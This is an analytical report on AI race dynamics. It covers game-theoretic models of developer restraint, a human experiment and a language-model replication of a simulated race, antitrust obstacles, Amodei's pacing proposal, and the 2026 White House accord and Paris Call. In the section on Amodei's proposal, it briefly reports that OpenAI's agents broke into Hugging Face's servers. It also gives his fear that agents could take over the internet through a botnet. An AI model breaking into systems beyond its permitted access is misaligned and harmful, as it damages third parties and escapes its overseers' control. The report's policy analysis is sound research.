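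When one developer holds back slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Each rival becomes a little more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with three or more developers, each rival also moves closer to an even chance of winning, where an extra month's lead improves its odds the most, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where *N* is the number of developers. If the prize is smaller, they speed up, and one developer's restraint is a substitute for its rivals' restraint.

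With three developers, the prize must be more than 3 times that value. In Gan's baseline it is exactly 3 times, so rivals don't react to a very small slowdown. With nine developers, it would have to be more than 63 times. This result applies only to small changes from a position where all developers are equal, but it is a reason not to assume that restraint spreads.

#### An accord without a speed limit

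The White House accord doesn't limit speed, and for the reason given in the last section, Gan doesn't think it will slow the race. Its audits could still reduce the risk by making developers devote more computing power to safety. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing developers would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4%.

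Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't help either, because each developer would gain by breaking it. That conclusion depends on developers choosing only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that broke such a pledge could expect its rivals to race in reply, which may be enough to deter it. Audits could then slow development even without a speed limit, if they let rivals see one another's progress sooner. But Gan notes that the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audit results.

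#### What Gan assumed

The 18 months and the 50% research share of racing developers are inputs to the model, which then calculates the 69 months. The 18 months comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also supplied the number of companies, the 75% risk at full speed and a 40% risk under strict safety rules. Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that half the danger comes from having powerful models and half from advancing to new ones, and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value.

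Some of these choices change the results considerably. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the common rule reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller improvement. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, a 50% research share is not an equilibrium at any strength of competition. If a common rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the risk would fall only to 47%.

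The model also leaves out what developers earn from customers during the race, so a developer loses nothing by diverting computing power from them. Real developers need that revenue, so the omission probably makes racing look more attractive than it is. The finding that restraint by one developer achieves much less than restraint by all of them is easier to believe than the 27% figure.

### People in a simulated race

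Models assume that developers respond to one another in a calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a rival. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs to play competing companies in a technology race.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more in the round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

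The winner could then lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers did not face this risk.

#### When safe and unsafe play are both equilibria

Suppose each player must choose either always safe or always unsafe. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and *p* is the maximum risk.

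- If both are always safe, each expects 50 + 9 × 1 = 59. A player that switches to always unsafe expects (1 − *p*)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − *p*). Safe play is stable if *p* is at least 0.515.
- If both are always unsafe, each expects (1 − *p*)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − *p*). A player that switches to always safe expects 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Unsafe play is stable if *p* is at most 0.921.

Between 0.515 and 0.921, both are therefore equilibria, and the 60% and 90% groups lie inside this range.

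The range disappears once players can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add two strategies that copy the opponent's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. It is then never an equilibrium for both players to always play safe, because either could make one unsafe move, play safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player runs a 10% risk and expects about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, players play unsafe in equilibrium. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start safe and copy each other, so both stay safe.

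In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, pacing is possible because developers can respond to one another. The results differ because of how much a response can reduce the gain from getting ahead. In the experiment, a lead of half a step wins the entire prize, and a player that always plays safe never takes back the lead. In the model, a small lead adds only a little profit, and a rival can soon reduce that gain by starting to race.

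#### What people chose

From the second round on, people played unsafely 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how safely they played.

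The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In one analysis of 2,888 decisions, the odds that a person would play unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This fits the idea that competitors answer one another, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The researchers examined this question only after their main predictions had failed. In another analysis, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the association was much smaller and just missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks from the start.

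The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. People who were behind played unsafely more often after a round in which both had been safe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. After a round in which the person had played unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimate was that people who were behind played unsafely less often.

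The experiment helps show how players respond to a single visible rival, but it is less useful for understanding shared catastrophe because the danger fell only on the winner. A player could protect itself by staying slightly behind, which wouldn't help a developer if its rival's model caused a disaster.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* repeated the race with language models as the players. It compared 420 sequences of play, 60 from each of seven models, with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

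GPT-5.4-nano's rate of unsafe play, 54%, was close to the human rate, but its moves depended much less on what its opponent had just done. When the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the next move, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive power for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, similar to that for people, even though it played much more safely on average. An average rate of unsafe play is therefore little guide to whether players respond to one another.

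The models were also sensitive to instructions. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Simulated developers' choices may therefore depend more on the prompt's wording, or on mistakes in following the game, than on the incentives a modeller wants to study.

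### Can rivals see how fast a developer is moving?

Conditional restraint works only if developers can tell how fast their rivals are moving soon enough to respond. In the experiment, each player saw the other's exact position after every round, but AI developers see much less of one another's progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, starts from the premise that the outside world can't see what is happening inside these companies.

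One candidate signal is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss trend in November 2026. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In December, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and noting that developers rarely share such data.

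Kaplan also explained why loss makes a poor limit by itself. It leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which can be a lot. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its o3 model scored 149, even though GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, which normally indicates a stronger model. A developer could also change its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests a model. A limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

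Rivals can't compare the published figures directly either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A rival could see that Anthropic was progressing faster than before, but not whether Anthropic was ahead.

Computing power is another possible signal, since data centres are hard to hide. But Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A commenter there points out that the strongest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Even so, 10²⁶ operations is the threshold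 in California's and New York's laws, so a model can advance the frontier without using enough computing power in training for those laws to apply.

A developer could instead disclose how it divides its computing power, which is the quantity in Gan's model. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every use of its chips. They argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, the error is a hundred times the 0.06% research share that Gan's common rule requires. Checks this accurate could verify a moderate slowdown but not a near-halt. An error that large matters in Gan's model, where the risk is 6% if all developers keep to a research share of 0.06% and 40% if they all use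 5%.

Speed may also be hard to define. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way degrees Celsius do for temperature. A claim that progress has doubled in speed may therefore reflect the test as much as the AI. Fudenberg and Koh avoid this problem by assuming that each unit of capability multiplies profit by the same factor, but nobody can use profit to measure the capability of an unreleased model.

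Unreleased models are the hardest for rivals to check, and they matter most for the lag. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, including internal tests of AI research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. A rival reading only published documents could not have checked Anthropic's conclusion.

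Anthropic plans to reduce this gap. It has proposed publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would shorten the lag for Anthropic's rivals, but Anthropic would learn no more about them unless they did the same. Evaluators might not need to publish sensitive details, since rivals could respond to a timely statement of whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace.

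For now, developers can quickly see rivals' release dates and published test reports, but they learn about rivals' internal progress late and in figures they can't compare. Responses to rivals' behaviour are therefore a more plausible explanation for release practices than for the speed of internal research. If developers slow internal research that rivals can't observe, a modeller should look first for other reasons, such as fear of an accident, a shortage of chips or a legal duty.

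## Check what happens when developers can talk and sign agreements

Developers can ask rivals about their plans instead of inferring them from published reports, and since 2023 they have had regular places to do so. This lets a modeller test why developers stay at the lax pair. Everyone in the base example prefers the strict pair, so if poor coordination were the only obstacle, open discussion should move them to it. If they stay at the lax pair after years of discussion, something else is probably keeping them there.

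| What blocks agreement | How it appears in the example | What the parties would probably ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to defect | With *d* = 2 and *c* = 3, a developer that breaks an agreement to wait gets 7 instead of 6 | Penalties that bind everyone |
| Disagreement over which pair is better | Light testing adds 4 to developers' payoffs, so they prefer the lax pair, 7 to 6 | Terms that contradict one another |
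| Distrust | The payoffs are the original ones, but each side doubts that two thirds of the other will be strict | Proof, or a pledge that starts only when enough others have signed |
| A legal bar | Expected damages are larger than the gain from moving together | A waiver or a new law |

Outsiders can often see these requests, though a company may also ask for things it doesn't need.

### Coalition-proof equilibria

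In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. In 1987 the economists Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a stricter test that also covers groups. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can gain from a joint change that its members would then keep to. A joint change doesn't count if some of those members could gain by switching to another change that would itself hold.

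Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, applied this idea to games with complementarities. Their result for games with several equilibria needs two conditions:

- The game is supermodular, so every agent's payoff has increasing differences.
- Every agent's payoff moves in one direction as others become stricter. For example, nobody is ever worse off because somebody else is stricter.

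If each developer benefits when others are stricter, the greatest equilibrium is coalition-proof. It is the only coalition-proof equilibrium if, in addition, all developers can talk to one another and strictly prefer it to every other equilibrium. If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is coalition-proof even when developers don't benefit from others being stricter.

Suppose a group of developers at the greatest equilibrium considers a new plan while everyone else's actions stay the same. The members will keep to the plan only if it is an equilibrium among themselves. Their current actions are already the strictest such equilibrium, so a new plan would make some members laxer and none stricter, and by the second condition nobody gains from that.

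The base example meets both conditions, so the strict pair is its only coalition-proof equilibrium. But the group that leaves the lax pair has to include both developers and evaluators. If all nine developers agree to wait without the evaluators, each developer's payoff drops from 3 to 1 until the evaluators respond. With nine developers and three evaluators, the smallest group that can move safely is seven developers and all three evaluators. Each of the seven developers then gets 6 instead of 3, and each evaluator gets 5 × 7/9, or about 3.9, instead of 2. The two remaining developers soon find that waiting is better for them too.

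The same test explains two of the failures in the table. With *d* = 2 and *c* = 3, an agreement to wait would not hold because each developer would gain by breaking it, so early release is coalition-proof even though both developers dislike it. When light testing adds 4 to developers' payoffs, the second condition fails because a developer that releases on schedule now prefers light testing. Both pairs are then coalition-proof, since developers would refuse to leave the lax pair and evaluators would refuse to leave the strict one. With one developer and one evaluator, the evaluator could pay the developer between 1 and 3 to get both to accept the strict pair, but paying the company it tests would compromise its independence.

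### Promises that everyone has a reason to make

Coalition-proofness assumes that people who agree on a sensible plan will believe one another. The game theorist Robert Aumann questioned this in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). In his example, two players each get 9 if both cooperate and 7 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who has decided not to cooperate still gets 8 instead of 7 if the other cooperates, so that player will promise to cooperate, just as a sincere player would. The listener therefore learns nothing from the promise and should keep any earlier doubts.

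The base example has the same feature on both sides. A developer that plans to release on schedule still gets 2 more if evaluators test thoroughly, so it gains by promising to wait. An evaluator that plans light tests also gets 2 more if developers wait, so it gains by promising to be thorough.

This follows from Milgrom and Roberts' second condition. If everyone benefits when others are stricter, everyone agrees that the strict pair is best but also has a reason to promise strictness without meaning it, so the promises are uninformative.

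A good reply to Aumann is that a developer that expects evaluators to believe its promise to wait also expects thorough testing, and under thorough testing it does better by keeping the promise. Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that such promises did help people coordinate, though they worked less well when people chose their action before sending the message. Talk may therefore help more than Aumann's argument implies, at least among people playing for small sums.

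A penalty for breaking promises removes the difficulty. A developer or an evaluator gains 2 from a lie that the other side believes, so lying is unprofitable if the penalty is greater than 2. The penalty makes the first announcement believable, but nobody needs it to keep to the strict pair once that pair is in place.

### Where developers talk

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared practices, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. So a lack of contact can't explain lax practices among these companies. But the forum admits only companies that build advanced models, and in the base example a meeting without evaluators leaves out half of the agreement.

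Anthropic and OpenAI have also run safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August 2025. In September 2026 Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now part of SpaceX), proposed a much wider version. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that he wants OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies to let rivals test their models before release.

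A rival benefits from finding a developer's faults even if the developer doesn't wait for the results, so it has its own reason to test thoroughly. But customers may not trust the rival's findings, and the rival learns what the developer can do. Joint testing also puts the same companies in both domains, so a modeller needs Aoki's linked games to represent it.

The third channel is a proposed standards body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. By mid-September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht. The brokers' authority can fine members and bar them from the business, under the supervision of a government agency. A standards body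 without those powers would mainly help developers agree on what a good test is.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, meaning illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

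The rule of reason leaves little room for a general appeal to safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept a defense that treated competition itself as harmful. Developers who defended a joint slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous would face the same difficulty.

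The legal risk therefore depends on what developers agree about. A common method for testing models is relatively easy to defend, because it can make products better and easier to compare. A common limit on the speed of development looks more like an agreement to restrict output. The legal publication Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the sharpest form of the problem, and quotes one leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do the same. That offer would suit a stag hunt well, because the developer would not hold back alone, but it is also an invitation to competitors to restrain themselves together.

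Legal uncertainty may discourage even the safer kinds of cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing, information sharing and resource pooling, even where they are demonstrably beneficial. Lawfare describes one remedy that needs no new law, which is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

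#### The suit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) says the suit presents paying subscribers as the potential victims.

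The complaint alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It relies on executives' statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The companies' obvious answer is that each decided for itself after reading the same news, and American courts require more than parallel conduct to establish an agreement.

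Whatever the outcome, the suit creates a problem for coordination. Public announcements are the easiest way out of a bad equilibrium in a stag hunt, but the plaintiffs are using them as evidence of a conspiracy.

The risk should still matter less in a coordination game than in a prisoner's dilemma. In the base example, developers and evaluators need to coordinate only once, to leave the lax pair. After that, waiting is each developer's best choice even without an agreement with its rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, developers need a lasting arrangement to watch one another and punish anyone who speeds up, as members of a cartel do.

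#### Proposed exemptions

Congress had enacted no exemption when the consumers sued, though Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bipartisan bill in July. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), the bill would create a narrow exemption for developers that share information about threats. That would protect some of the Frontier Model Forum's work, but not an agreement on speed.

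Others think developers shouldn't get an exemption at all. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a different way to structure safety talks. Coalition-proofness doesn't help settle this dispute, because it depends only on the payoffs of the agents in the game. Customers aren't in the game, so a pact that only raises prices can pass the same test as one that makes AI safer.

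### Amodei's proposal and the replies

The statements in the lawsuit began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By slowing down, he meant that companies would continue development but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it.

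The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is "legally challenging" and needs government support.
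3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

These requests match three rows of the table. Embedded evaluators address distrust, a legal requirement for rivals addresses the temptation to defect, and government support addresses the legal bar. Amodei may be covering every possibility, but making all three requests suggests that Anthropic doesn't see the problem as coordination alone.

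*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Two days after the essay, Stan reports, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day its policy chief confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Antitrust law had therefore not prevented talks, though it may still prevent a binding limit on speed. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

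The American government was less receptive. On 29 September President Trump promised not to limit AI development, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He described AI as a race with China that has no second place, and said he saw little reason to cooperate while America was leading. This makes Amodei's third step unlikely for now, and his second step harder.

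#### Do such rules protect the leaders?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace when his company is winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's essay gives this objection some support. He argues for coordinated pacing partly because developers would gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but if every company kept its commercial position, those that are behind would stay behind.

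Smaller developers have a related complaint about who takes part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies attended a White House meeting in August, and that smaller developers were unhappy that the government was keeping its rules private. Smaller developers can't prepare for rules they haven't seen, and their larger competitors may have helped write those rules.

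The same duty can also affect developers differently. Suppose an outside audit costs any developer 0.5, which the base example's payoffs already include. Under thorough testing, a large developer would gain 1.5 from waiting before subtracting the audit's cost, and 1 after. A developer with a fifth of its sales might gain only 0.3 before the audit's cost, and so lose 0.2 after it. Requiring both to wait would then help the large developer and hurt the small one, even if the rule made both of their models safer.

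The safety case could still be correct. A public subsidy for small developers' audits would remove the disadvantage in this example. If the leaders asked for compulsory audits but opposed the subsidy, that would be some evidence that they wanted protection from competition.

### The agreements of September and November 2026

Sources give two names for what the companies signed at the White House on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as do Hiscott and Hendrycks. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes the same meeting, six companies and four points, including the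 phrase "robust internal controls". The two names almost certainly refer to one document, so a modeller should count it once.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The details below come from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | President Trump, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
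| Notable absences | Chinese developers and Mistral | The United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Main duties | Control and monitor models in training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Further talks or rules | Regular meetings on standards, and possible laws later | No deadlines or common risk limits |
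| Enforcement | No announced mechanism; Trump called it "morally binding" | A safety group said that it "lacks teeth" |

Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start".

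#### If developers face a coordination game

In a coordination game, an agreement without penalties can work if each side can learn from it what the other will do. The accord has some of the qualities this requires. Its signatories are prominent, they signed publicly on the same day, and each knows the others signed.

But too few developers may have signed to change the evaluator's choice. The Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, and five of them signed. Nvidia also signed but isn't one of the nine. If those five waited for outside tests and the other four didn't, an evaluator would get about 2.8 from thorough testing and 3.1 from light testing, so it would still test lightly. If the domain includes only the five American developers, all of them have signed and thorough testing is the better choice. The result depends on which developers the evaluator expects to work with, so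 the modeller has to find that out separately.

The accord's content is a bigger weakness. It requires an outside assessment of a company's controls, but none of the four duties that Mascellino describes requires the company to wait for the result before a release, so a developer could comply and still release on schedule. Evaluators didn't sign the accord, so developers have learned nothing about how thorough the tests will be. The signatories could use their regular meetings to fix both problems by inviting evaluators to help write a shared rule on timing.

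The Paris Call gives evaluators even less to rely on, because a signatory can decide that outside testing isn't appropriate. Its alerts may be more useful, because a developer that hears quickly about a rival's accident learns about a danger its own models may share and has a reason to act whatever other developers do.

#### If developers face a prisoner's dilemma

With *d* = 2 and *c* = 3, a developer gains 1 by releasing early while its rival waits. An announcement doesn't change this, so an agreement deters early release only if the expected penalty for breaking it is above 1. If auditors detect only one breach in four, the penalty has to be above 4. Better detection can partly make up for lighter penalties, and heavier penalties for weaker detection, but the agreement needs some of both.

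The accord provides for auditors but announces no penalty, and in Gan's model it does not change the incentive to race. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself will reduce the risks. If developers face a prisoner's dilemma, he is largely right that the accord won't reduce the risks. Embarrassment might be enough of a penalty for some breaches, but only if the public hears about them.

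Embedded evaluators would do more, because they could see a breach before release. They would make promises more informative, since a developer that planned to break its word would have more to lose by letting them in. They could also help conditional restraint last, under the conditions Fudenberg and Koh set out, by shortening the time that rivals' progress stays hidden. But Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. The FRONTIER Act would make evaluators compulsory, and a standards body with powers like those of the brokers' authority could add penalties. Neither the Act nor such a body was in place when the companies signed the accord.

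Nobody has announced penalties for breaking the accord, so what its signatories do next will be informative. If a developer keeps a promise even though it loses customers by doing so, a simple prisoner's dilemma is less likely to describe its position. Keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is much weaker evidence, and Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had already promised to.

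## Compare the model with what developers did from 2023 to 2026

The two-domain model can fit almost any history after the fact. If a practice lasted, a modeller can call it part of the strict pair, and if it faded, the modeller can say that a shock moved developers to the lax pair. It is therefore safer to write down the predictions of the model and its rivals before looking at the record.

Four signs are visible from outside a company. The table applies them to the practice of waiting for outside testing.

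| Explanation | Do practices move together? | Do they outlast their cause? | Does one developer's change precede others'? | Does discussion alone change them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual support between domains | Developers and evaluators move in the same direction | Yes, once enough of both sides have switched | Not necessarily, because the share of evaluators matters more | Yes, if both developers and evaluators take part |
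| Prisoner's dilemma | Developers are all lax, whatever evaluators do | No | No, because each would be lax anyway | No |
| Imitation | Developers become alike, whatever evaluators do | Often, until somebody reviews the practice | Yes, and followers reuse its wording | Yes, if it spreads a template |
| Shared external shock | Everyone affected changes at about the same time | No | Only by chance | No |
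| Legal compulsion | Developers that the law covers change near the deadline | No | Only if some comply early | No |

The prisoner's dilemma row assumes that developers choose only once. If they choose repeatedly and stay strict because they fear retaliation, one developer's lapse should lead others to lapse too.

Only mutual support and imitation predict that developers will keep waiting after the original reason for waiting is gone. To distinguish the two, a modeller needs to know what developers do when evaluators become less thorough. Imitators would keep waiting, at least until someone questioned whether it was worthwhile.

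### Publishing a framework

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI assessment by Williams and Freund. They add that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, as one would expect if developers imitate each other.

But governments were also asking for such documents. On 27 October 2023, six leading companies released safety policies on the same day because the British government had asked them to before its AI Safety Summit. The government published its own list of 42 recommended practices that day, as Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues note in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*.

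The next push came at the Seoul summit in May 2024. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that by that September only four companies had published full frameworks, and another 13 had promised at Seoul to produce them before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Twelve companies eventually kept the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

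California's law requiring frameworks took effect in January 2026, less than eleven months after the Paris deadline. In between, developers kept their frameworks without an American legal duty. That is some evidence of persistence, but the period was short, and companies could anticipate the law for part of it.

Developers have also revised their frameworks repeatedly. These are the main revisions that Stelling and colleagues, Williams and Freund, and the Future of Life Institute describe.

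| Date | Framework | Notable content |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements in response to a rival's weak safeguards |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Google DeepMind may compare its models' added risk with competitors'; an "appropriate governance function" replaces three named review councils |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Drops the pledge to pause; adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
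| 7 April 2026 | Meta, version 2 | Gives more detail on how dangers could arise, including loss of control |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Has a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe |

### Publishing test results

Leading American developers commonly publish test results, but not always. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a report much like a system card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's cyberattack abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, no longer contained those thresholds.

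Other developers kept publishing system cards. That counts against the idea that each publishes only because its rivals do, although one lapse by a company outside the top three is a weak test. Publication after January 2026 is little evidence of the developers' own reasons, because California's law began to require some of this disclosure that month.

Anthropic's risk reports are a newer practice. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models it thinks add significant risk. Williams and Freund hoped other companies would copy the practice. If some do so before a law requires it, that would be evidence of imitation.

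### Outside testing before release

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had established partnerships with outside testers, and Meta had increased its use of them, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute's reviewers found little of substance to assess at the other five companies, and found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its own safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence.

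The timing of outside testing is another weakness. OpenAI told the institute that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A developer can therefore hold back a public release until outside findings arrive while its own staff already use the model widely.

One developer, xAI, has clearly weakened its promise. In February 2025, it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards, but by August it said in its framework only that it might give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read includes a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

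These sources describe what developers do, but the base example also needs a dated record of how thorough evaluators were. Without it, a modeller can't tell whether better tests led developers to start waiting or the reverse.

### Pledges to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it reached a new level of capability without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause made the promise conditional from the start. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it applied if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

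The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges, and that some of them cited competitors' behaviour when they did so. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost", and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry.

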